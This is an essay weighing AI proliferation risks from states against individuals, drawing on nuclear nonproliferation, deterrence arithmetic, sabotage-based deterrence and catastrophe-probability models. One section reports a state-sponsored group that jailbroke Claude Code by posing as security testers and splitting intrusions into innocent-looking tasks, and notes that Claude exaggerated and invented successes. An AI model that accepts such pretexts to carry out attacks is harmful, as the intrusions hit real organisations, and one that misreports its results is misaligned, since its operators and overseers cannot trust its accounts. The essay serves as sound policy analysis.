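A government that wants its own frontier AI needs data centres, specialists and a lot of money, and its rivals can see and threaten most of these. A person who wants to misuse a downloaded model needs a suitable computer and some privacy. Governments can do much more harm with AI than individuals can, but other governments can restrain them in ways that don't work on somebody they can't find. The two kinds of spread are connected, because governments that compete over AI have reasons to welcome open releases, which anyone can download.

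### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Treaties and alliances helped limit the spread, and so did the difficulty of getting the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as possibly enough for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and concentrating it for a weapon usually takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Such a plant takes years to build, and inspectors and spies can look for its buildings and for orders of unusual parts. In 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which helped expose the network that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan used to sell the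 technology abroad.

Model weights are much easier to move than uranium. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 is 753 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 100 minutes, with no physical shipment to intercept. The owner of uranium can detect a theft by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments treat AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium, by tracking their location and keeping them from dangerous actors. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and very few factories can make the best ones.

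But chips have far more legitimate buyers than weapons-grade uranium does, so a large order isn't suspicious in itself. A chip can also train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its material. Most importantly, chips limit who can train a model much more than who can run one. Chip controls may hold back a government that wants to lead in AI, but they protect the public from individuals only until somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous enough model.

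The controls may also hold back governments less than their supporters hope. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. But Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. Both claims could be true, since GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the best American models.

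### Five points of comparison

| | A state with frontier AI | A person with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model, plus an army and spies to use it | A desktop computer or rented hardware |
| Number of actors | Few | Anyone who can download the files |
| Attribution | Often possible, sometimes slow | Difficult, especially after a single attack |
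| Deterrence | Works best against the gravest acts | Fails if the person is hidden, careless or willing to die |
| Chokepoints | Chips, data centres, electricity, specialists | Hardware for the largest models, and materials for physical attacks |

A state's resources make it more dangerous than an individual, but also more exposed. It can give the same model to trained hackers, weapons laboratories and intelligence officers, who can do things with it that a hobbyist can't. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily hide them underground. A person running AI on one machine has no such facility to hide.

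A small number of states can watch one another, negotiate and learn something of how the others behave, but nobody can negotiate with everyone who has downloaded a model. Armed groups fall between states and individuals. Berger, in *The Asymmetry of Adaptation*, argues that these groups adopt new technology faster than states because bureaucracy, law and ethics constrain them less. He cites 440 reported cases of such groups using armed drones between 2016 and 2022. The argument is convincing about speed, but a group that adopts a tool quickly may still lack the people and money to use it on a large scale.

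Berger's drone examples also show how physical weapons can provide evidence about their suppliers. The Qasef-1, a drone used by the Houthi movement in Yemen, is nearly identical to an Iranian model, and investigators found American and Swiss electronics in it. Authorities intercepted a shipment of Japanese parts before it reached Yemen. If a state gave a group an AI model's weights instead, there might be no parts to trace or intercept.

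### Who carried out the attack?

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

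The human operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims.

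Anthropic could reconstruct all this because Claude is a hosted model. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company expressed "high confidence" in its attribution, but Anthropic's full report doesn't set out the evidence for this, so outsiders can't check it. The methods alone wouldn't have identified a state either, since the group relied overwhelmingly on hacking tools anyone can download. Anthropic warns that groups with less experience and money may now be able to do the same.

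Investigators can often identify the state behind an attack, because states attack repeatedly, have recognisable interests and are already watched by foreign intelligence services, though this can take months. The ransomware WannaCry spread around the world in May 2017, and the US government publicly blamed North Korea that December. WannaCry used an exploit reportedly developed by the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit a month before the attack, and nobody has publicly established who they were.

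The spread of AI to individuals also makes it harder to identify a state as the source of an attack. When only a few governments can carry out a certain kind of attack, investigators have few suspects. If thousands of people can do it, a government can blame criminals, and investigators have to take that claim seriously.

### When a threat of retaliation works

A threat deters an attacker who expects to lose more than they gain. Let *p* be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, *C* the cost of that retaliation to the attacker, and *B* the benefit of the attack. A rational attacker holds back if

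*p* × *C* > *B*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. A state with a 50% chance of facing retaliation expects to lose 50, which is more than it would gain, so it holds back. A person on a private machine might face only a 5% chance, for an expected loss of 5, and so goes ahead. Retaliation also does little to deter someone who intends to die in the attack, or a careless operator who never weighs the gain against the risk.

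The formula also explains why deterrence fails against much of what states do. Governments spy on one another constantly because the victims rarely retaliate severely, so *C* is small even when *p* is large. The attackers in the 2025 campaign lost their Claude accounts, and no heavier penalty is publicly known. Deterrence between states is more reliable when an attack would be so destructive that the victim would almost certainly respond.

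### Would more AI powers make the world safer?

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread might. He reasoned that a few weapons able to survive an attack are enough to deter one, because no likely conquest is worth losing several cities. Leaders can see this in advance, whereas those who went to war in 1914 could still imagine a quick victory. Waltz expected even harsh or unstable governments to be careful, since they want to stay in power.

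Sagan answered that the organisations that control the weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes. A new nuclear state may have weak civilian control over its army, have an accident, or tempt a neighbour to destroy its weapons before they are ready. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm went off, and pilots ran to planes armed with nuclear weapons. Both sides of the debate could later cite the 1999 war between India and Pakistan, which began a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons but stayed limited.

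Waltz's argument is hard to apply to AI. Governments know what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but they can't be sure what a rival's unreleased model can do, and may wrongly believe that their own would bring victory. Waltz also assumed that some weapons would survive a first strike, but Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country with superintelligent AI could undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. His argument applies even less well to individuals, because they have no cities that a rival could threaten.

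Sagan's worry about accidents transfers better. The more organisations run powerful AI, the more chances there are for a mistake like the one that let an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems. A lone operator has even fewer checks than a badly run army. Nuclear forces commonly require two people to act together to use a weapon, but a person running an agent at home has no colleague who can refuse. However, a government's mistake usually involves a much more powerful system.

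### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state.
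2. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to, so they would rather sabotage its project than wait.
3. They could do so, because frontier AI depends on large data centres, fragile supply chains and poorly protected companies.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make a bid for dominance in the first place.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a rival's AI project to missile strikes on its data centres. The scheme includes agreed steps of escalation, communication between rivals, inspections, and data centres built far from cities, to prevent a small incident from becoming a war. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, so Hendrycks and Khoja say it can work even if nobody identifies the saboteur.

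Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't observe one another's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 apparently surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Work spread over a dozen laboratories is hard to follow, a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the spying could cause a crisis. A government could miss a real bid for dominance and lose everything, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for such a bid and start a war.

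Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and communication would reduce the danger. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about whether MAIM would work. A government still has to decide when to attack, and inspections need the cooperation of the rival being inspected.

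Researchers at the think tank RAND raised a different difficulty. Halting a project costs a state about as much as having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives the state little extra reason to halt. Let *V* be the value of success, *q* the chance that sabotage works, and *K* the added cost of racing, including protection for the data centres and the risk of war. Racing pays if

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *K*

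If success is worth 1,000 and the added cost is 50, sabotage deters the racer only if it works more than 95% of the time. The larger the prize, the more reliable sabotage has to be, and MAIM assumes that the prize is enormous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can raise the costs step by step, and that their scheme would still be useful if it only slowed a determined racer and steered it away from the riskiest methods.

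Hendrycks and Khoja say states shouldn't cross the line into an "intelligence recursion", in which AI would carry out AI research entirely by itself. David Abecassis objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either side could gain a decisive advantage when the US and China are probably only months apart. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast AI can improve itself, a question that Cold War history can't settle.

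*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the more basic objection that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If that is correct, the threats would not settle into a stable peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient to attack, without disrupting American progress. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends resilience along with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience conflicts with MAIM to some extent, because a project that can survive sabotage is harder to deter with the threat of it.

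None of this restrains a lone operator, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't rely on it to. They would deter rival states with threats, but limit the capabilities of terrorists and other rogue actors, who may not respond to threats. This second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, means controlling chips, protecting weights from theft and keeping safeguards on the models people use. It can work while a company keeps its weights secret. After an open release, chip controls and safeguards on hosted models offer much less protection, and destroying the developer's data centre would not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

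### A state doesn't need a stripped model

An individual who wants capable AI without safeguards usually has to use a model that somebody else built, whereas a government can train its own and never teach it to refuse requests. A government may also have legal power over the companies that can train such models. Arnold writes that leading Chinese AI firms have close ties to their government and have to assist it when it asks.

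Governments can also ask for models with fewer restrictions. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the model with versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ran without their external filters but kept their trained refusals. CAISI had a good reason for this access, because it wanted to measure what the models could do, but an ordinary customer couldn't have got the same versions.

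A company may refuse what a government asks for, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the armed forces and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.

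Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. The company filed a petition in Washington on 9 March under a 2018 law on government purchasing (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the majority considered it the defence secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

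The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis, since an army doesn't want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it may carry out. But the dispute also shows how weak a developer's limits are against a government. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping its limits, though it didn't force the company to hand over an unrestricted model, and it remains free to buy from others or build its own systems. A lone customer who objects to those limits has no such power over the developer and has to deceive it or go elsewhere.

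The remaining route is theft, and states have the best-equipped attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". Arnold thinks Chinese spies may have an easier task than American ones, because Western laboratories are less secure and American society is more open. No thefts had been confirmed as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence that none had occurred, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep it secret.

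Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Copying a model the size of GLM-5.3 out of a building would take 100 minutes at one gigabit per second. At a thousandth of that speed it would take about 70 days, which gives staff more time to notice. An insider with physical access might avoid the limit. A government can also train its own model on the answers of someone else's model, which doesn't require the weights.

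A state that stole weights would probably keep them secret to preserve its advantage, so the theft would spread the model to only one more government. But governments lose control of secrets too, as happened with the exploit behind WannaCry. A leak of frontier weights would be worse in one respect, because no patch could remove the model's general abilities, whereas software makers can fix the flaw behind an exploit.

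### June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no way to tell Americans from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone (Schneier, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, 2026).

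The government acted because of the jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that other public models could do the same. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented because it used export controls, which had governed transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the mere use of a model.

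Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the next day. CAISI dates the release of its weights to 16 June, four days after the order. Within a week the model topped the rankings for openly available models, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's models were still offline at that point. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

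The order can't have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes far longer than a day. GLM-5.2 also didn't replace what Anthropic had withdrawn. On CAISI's test of exploits for known flaws in Chrome, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, which was still on sale, and 57% for Mythos Preview. It refused most requests that openly stated a criminal purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. For about two weeks, people could download this Chinese model while the US government blocked their access to a stronger American one with much stricter safeguards.

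Schneier argues that the order couldn't help, because the problem is the general rise in AI capability rather than any one model, and a real solution would need collective action that isn't possible at present. That may be too dismissive, since a government facing a model well ahead of all others could use a few weeks' delay to repair important systems. But in June the disputed abilities were already available elsewhere, and the delay also kept the models from people who would have used them for defence. The order took effect within hours only because a company could switch the models off. No government could have GLM-5.2 switched off this way once its weights were public.

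### How rivalry between states helps individuals

A country can win users by giving its models away, even if they are slightly behind. Foreign companies that build on those models may then buy the country's chips and cloud services, and they have less reason to depend on a rival country. Axios reports that open models could make China's AI industry more attractive to companies looking for alternatives to expensive American models. The June order gave those companies another reason to switch, because it showed that Washington can cut off a hosted American model without warning.

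The leading country may respond by encouraging open models of its own. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended this partly because such models could become a global standard. Both countries then have a strategic reason to tolerate releases they might otherwise restrict, and a criminal in either country can download the models both publish.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, so it is hard to say how much rivalry adds to the incentive. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Investors were evidently willing to pay for a company that gives away its best-known product, whether or not Beijing gained from it.

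Rivalry can also discourage open releases, because a government that considers a model a military asset will want to keep it from its enemies. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models that it hasn't made public. This suggests that governments will support open releases most when their companies are behind, and restrict them as models become more useful for war. So far, governments haven't kept models that can write exploits from the public. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, and anyone who removes that model's safeguards can use it against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones.

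## Which is the greater danger, many individuals or a few states?

States currently pose the greater danger of mass killing, because a government that attempts it has a good chance of succeeding and a lone operator has very little. AI could change this by raising the lone operator's chance. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how far it would have to rise.

### Attempts and successes

Let *N* be the number of actors who could attempt some catastrophic act, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each actor then causes a catastrophe in that year with probability *ps*. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *ps*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

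*P* = 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Nps*)

The approximation works well when *ps* is small, and *Nps* is the average number of successes a year. For illustration, we can assume that ten states each have a 1% chance of trying and a million individuals each have a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody has measured the real figures.

| Actors | Attempts a year, on average | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success a year |
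|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states | 0.1 | 50% | 4.9% |
| A million individuals | 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| A million individuals | 1 | 5% | 4.9% |
| A million individuals | 1 | 100% | 63% |

The individuals make ten times as many attempts as the states, so the two groups are equally likely to cause a catastrophe when about 5% of the individuals' attempts succeed. AI can raise *N* by giving more people access to a capable model, and *s* by helping each person get further. A tenfold rise in both would increase the individuals' annual chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 63%.

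*N* should include only people who could make a serious attempt, not everyone with a chatbot. People who could attempt an attack only with an easier tool are also probably less able than those who could manage without it, so a larger *N* may come with a lower average *s*.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar arithmetic to the survival of civilisation. He counted only people who already had the means to end it, and combined *p* and *s* into one yearly chance that such a person does so. For nuclear weapons he counted about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology he used a proxy, the roughly 180,000 people who had authored at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years.

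Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calculated that if 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it would last a median of 231 years. With 30,000 people, the median would be 23 years, and by the same formula, with 180,000 it would be less than four. The two nuclear leaders would be as dangerous as those 180,000 people only if each had a 9% chance of ending civilisation every year. The four-year figure isn't a forecast, because Sotos was imagining a technique that nobody had yet described, and publishing papers on genetics doesn't make someone able to end civilisation.

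### How much harm each success does

The 5% figure assumes that a state and an individual do equal harm when they succeed. Suppose instead that each successful attack by a state kills 100 million people. At 0.05 successes a year, the ten states would cause an average of 5 million deaths a year, though most years would have none. If 1% of individuals' attempts succeed, individuals match that average only if each success kills 500 million people. If every attempt succeeds, each has to kill 5 million.

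One bombing a year that kills 50 people would cause far fewer deaths than a state could, but a contagious disease released by an individual could cause as many. So which group poses the greater risk of mass death depends mostly on whether individuals can obtain a weapon that spreads by itself.

The answer also depends on how many steps an attack requires. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson model a biological attack as a chain of steps an actor must complete. In their model, more powerful actors are rarer but more likely to complete each step. They find that a powerful actor is more likely to be responsible for an attack, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

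In a simplified model, ten strong actors complete each step 80% of the time, a million weak ones complete it 10% of the time, and each actor tries once. With six steps, the strong actors produce 2.6 successes on average and the weak ones produce 1. With five steps, the strong actors produce 3.3 and the weak ones 10. An AI that did one of the six steps for its user could therefore reverse the ranking. So could one that raised the weak actors' chance at each step from 10% to 12%, if the strong actors gained nothing from it.

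### How many people want mass death?

Bostrom argues that in a large enough population somebody will be willing to do almost anything, however self-defeating. Rare motives therefore matter much more once a capability becomes common. If one actor in a million has apocalyptic motives, a group of ten has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one, while a group of a million will include one on average.

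People with such motives exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists fanatics who believe the world must end to be saved, ecoterrorists who want to save nature from humans, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. It also lists negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Some versions of their philosophy seem to imply that a world with nobody in it would be better, though hardly any of the philosophers who discuss this idea plan to act on it.

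Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, looked for non-state groups and individuals who had wanted to destroy humanity or civilisation. One group, RISE, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. In 1989 a radical environmental journal published an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. But such people's ambitions have always far exceeded their abilities, and Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will threaten humanity's survival in the near to medium term.

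Part of their reasoning is that such an attack is much harder for one person than for a group, and a group needs members who all accept the goal. People join ordinary terrorist movements for family ties, romance or thrills, but few would help end the world for those reasons. This protection weakens if AI can replace the other members, as it has begun to do in hacking, though much less in laboratory work.

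Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in Tokyo, is the standard example of a group that wanted to end humanity, but its aims are in doubt. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that it wanted to start an apocalyptic war. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) cites interviews in which members told the researcher Juergensmeyer that they had expected others to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan afterwards. If so, Aum didn't want to end humanity. This bears more on the risk of extinction than on the risk of mass death, because a group that plans to survive can still kill millions.

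FJehn also links the 2025 bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic to "efilism", an ideology that opposes bringing new life into the world. The bomber apparently had something like an apocalyptic motive, but even with a chatbot's help he built only a conventional bomb.

This evidence consists of individual cases, so *p* could easily be ten or a hundred times higher or lower than one in a million. The estimate should also include carelessness. Sotos counts folly, ineptitude and poor design along with hatred, because his formula uses the chance of a disaster from any cause. If careless operators are a hundred times as common as malicious ones, but each careless act is a hundredth as likely to end in catastrophe, the two groups are equally dangerous.

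### Attacks that aren't independent

The formula treats actors as independent, but a new model reaches everyone on the same day, and attackers copy one another. Suppose individuals cause an average of one catastrophe a year. If the catastrophes are independent, 63% of years have at least one. If they come in waves, with ten in one year and none in the next nine, only 10% of years have any, but each of those years has ten.

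Defenders also learn, and if the first catastrophe led them to reduce *s* by nine tenths, individuals would cause about two catastrophes in ten years instead of ten. Bostrom gives a reason to expect more attacks instead, since the first would make the idea familiar to everyone else who might be tempted. Sotos stops his calculation at the first attack because, if it is bad enough, nobody will be left to learn from it.

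AI will affect both attackers and defenders. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it could tip the balance towards either side. They cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Independence is an even worse assumption for states. A war involves at least two governments, and a crisis makes all of them more dangerous at once. If a crisis raised each state's yearly chance of an attempt from 1% to 10%, the risk from the ten states would rise from 4.9% to 40%. This could happen even if no leader wanted mass death, since, as Bostrom points out, an ordinary leader might launch a nuclear attack for fear that the enemy is about to do the same. The behaviour of a few governments can therefore change much faster than the average behaviour of a million individuals.

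### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous act doesn't require bad motives either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe cases where each of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

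In the model, a step has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* people estimates it as *V* plus a random error of their own, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose *V* is negative, so that nobody should act. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, each person wrongly goes ahead with probability

*q* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1, then *q* is about 16%. With four people the chance of a mistaken act is already about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, and a group's average estimate tends to be close to the truth. But the most hopeful person decides what happens, and in a larger group that person is likely to be further from the truth.

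The same reasoning applies to open-weight releases. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. If the five agreed to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong for any model to be published, and the chance of that is about 6%.

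Developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so their errors aren't independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be 20%, and voting wouldn't reduce it. If the 20% for each developer is right, the chance of a release is probably between 20% and 67%. That 20% could be too low, because in the model everyone acts for the common good, while real developers also have investors and competitors.

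*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle. In one version of their model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. But a developer has to recognise that it is in such a situation and guess how many others are in it too, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

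*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues warn against it, but they also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that people may remember such successes better than the failures. Publishing model weights calls for extra caution, because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold them but not a decision to publish them.

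The curse makes the dangers from individuals and from powerful institutions hard to separate, because a few companies and governments decide which weights become public, and one mistaken release can add many people to *N*. National laws only partly solve this. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to their own country's rules, the same problem appears between countries, and the country that views the risky step most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

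### Why some people rank individuals first

The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk of a biological catastrophe to non-state actors. Its author accepts that bioterrorism has been extremely rare and weak, but thinks this is mainly because the technology was unavailable, and that many people and groups would want to use it if it became widely available. States have less reason to, since a contagious weapon could infect their own population.

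Fear of infecting its own people did not stop the Soviet Union from working on genetically engineered smallpox, so this fear cannot be relied on to deter states. The author still expects a state to use such a weapon deliberately about as rarely as a nuclear one, and attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidents and unauthorised releases, but warns against taking the numbers too literally. The think tank CNAS (2024) also considers large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, but finds the record of attempts by lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups unnerving.

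*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought attackers might have the advantage in hacking, at least in the short term, and argues that open-weight models add to this advantage.

The case for ranking individuals first therefore depends mostly on a prediction that *s* will rise. The laboratory trial with beginners gives that prediction little support so far, though the trial was small and used models that are now old.

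### Why others rank states and large institutions first

States have killed far more people than terrorists have. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, according to Breaking Defense. Sotos notes that Stalin's government killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 alone. He adds that Stalin couldn't have done this in Switzerland, because the Soviet security apparatus made him so dangerous.

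FJehn reviews an argument by Kemp that large institutions produce nearly all the risk to humanity, because nobody else has the resources. Two countries hold almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, and only a few companies can build the most powerful AI models. These institutions don't want a catastrophe, but they compete for profit or power and leave the public to bear much of the risk. The argument is convincing about who builds dangerous technology but less convincing about who can use it afterwards, because a company that publishes a model's weights lets people without its resources use the model.

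Time's *Weapons of mass destruction AI security gap* argues that AI companies and others who work on these risks pay so much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" that they neglect states, organised terrorist groups and weapons other than pandemic viruses. According to CSIS, one reason terrorist groups prefer reliable methods is that a failed operation can expose a whole network. That reason applies less to a loner who has no network to lose.

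A malevolent individual can also come to control a state. FJehn describes a report in which Althaus and Baumann trace some of history's worst atrocities to dictators such as Hitler and Stalin, who combined narcissism, sadism and similar traits with a government's resources. Such a leader has the rare motives people fear in a lone attacker, but a much better chance of success. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike.

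### Those who fear concentrated power most

Some people worry less about either kind of attack than about a small group using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of similar gravity to something like democracy. The experts assessed this chance both if companies and governments carry on as before and if they take cost-effective precautions.

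| Source of harm | Carrying on as before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The difference between weapons and cyberattacks and centralised power is too small to rank them. In the first scenario, the 95% interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for centralised power. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included centralised power. The survey also can't show whether individuals or states are more dangerous, because the weapons and cyberattacks category covers attacks by both. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages are expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

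*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that gives part of this explanation. Governments and companies have always needed people's labour and consent, so workers could check them by striking, customers by leaving and citizens by voting. These checks may weaken as AI replaces people.

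Measures against one danger can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that open weights give more people a chance to misuse AI, but that restricting powerful AI to a few actors risks a massive concentration of power. In the illustrative arithmetic, reducing the number of states with dangerous AI from ten to one would cut the yearly risk from states from 4.9% to 0.5%. But if the remaining government, with nobody left to fear, became more likely to attempt something catastrophic, and the yearly chance of an attempt rose from 1% to 10%, the risk would rise to 5%.

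## What can be done about operators who ignore every rule?

Rules about how to run AI won't stop an operator who means to break them. But that operator depends on other people, most of whom obey the law, such as the developer who publishes the model's weights, the website that distributes them and the company that sells synthetic DNA. Governments can regulate these suppliers and protect the likely targets. All of these measures leave gaps, and many burden people who have done nothing wrong.

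### Developers who decide what to publish

A developer has complete control over a model only until it publishes the weights. OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss on marginal risk, after finding that even a version trained to do harm added little to what people could already get. This reasoning is good for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

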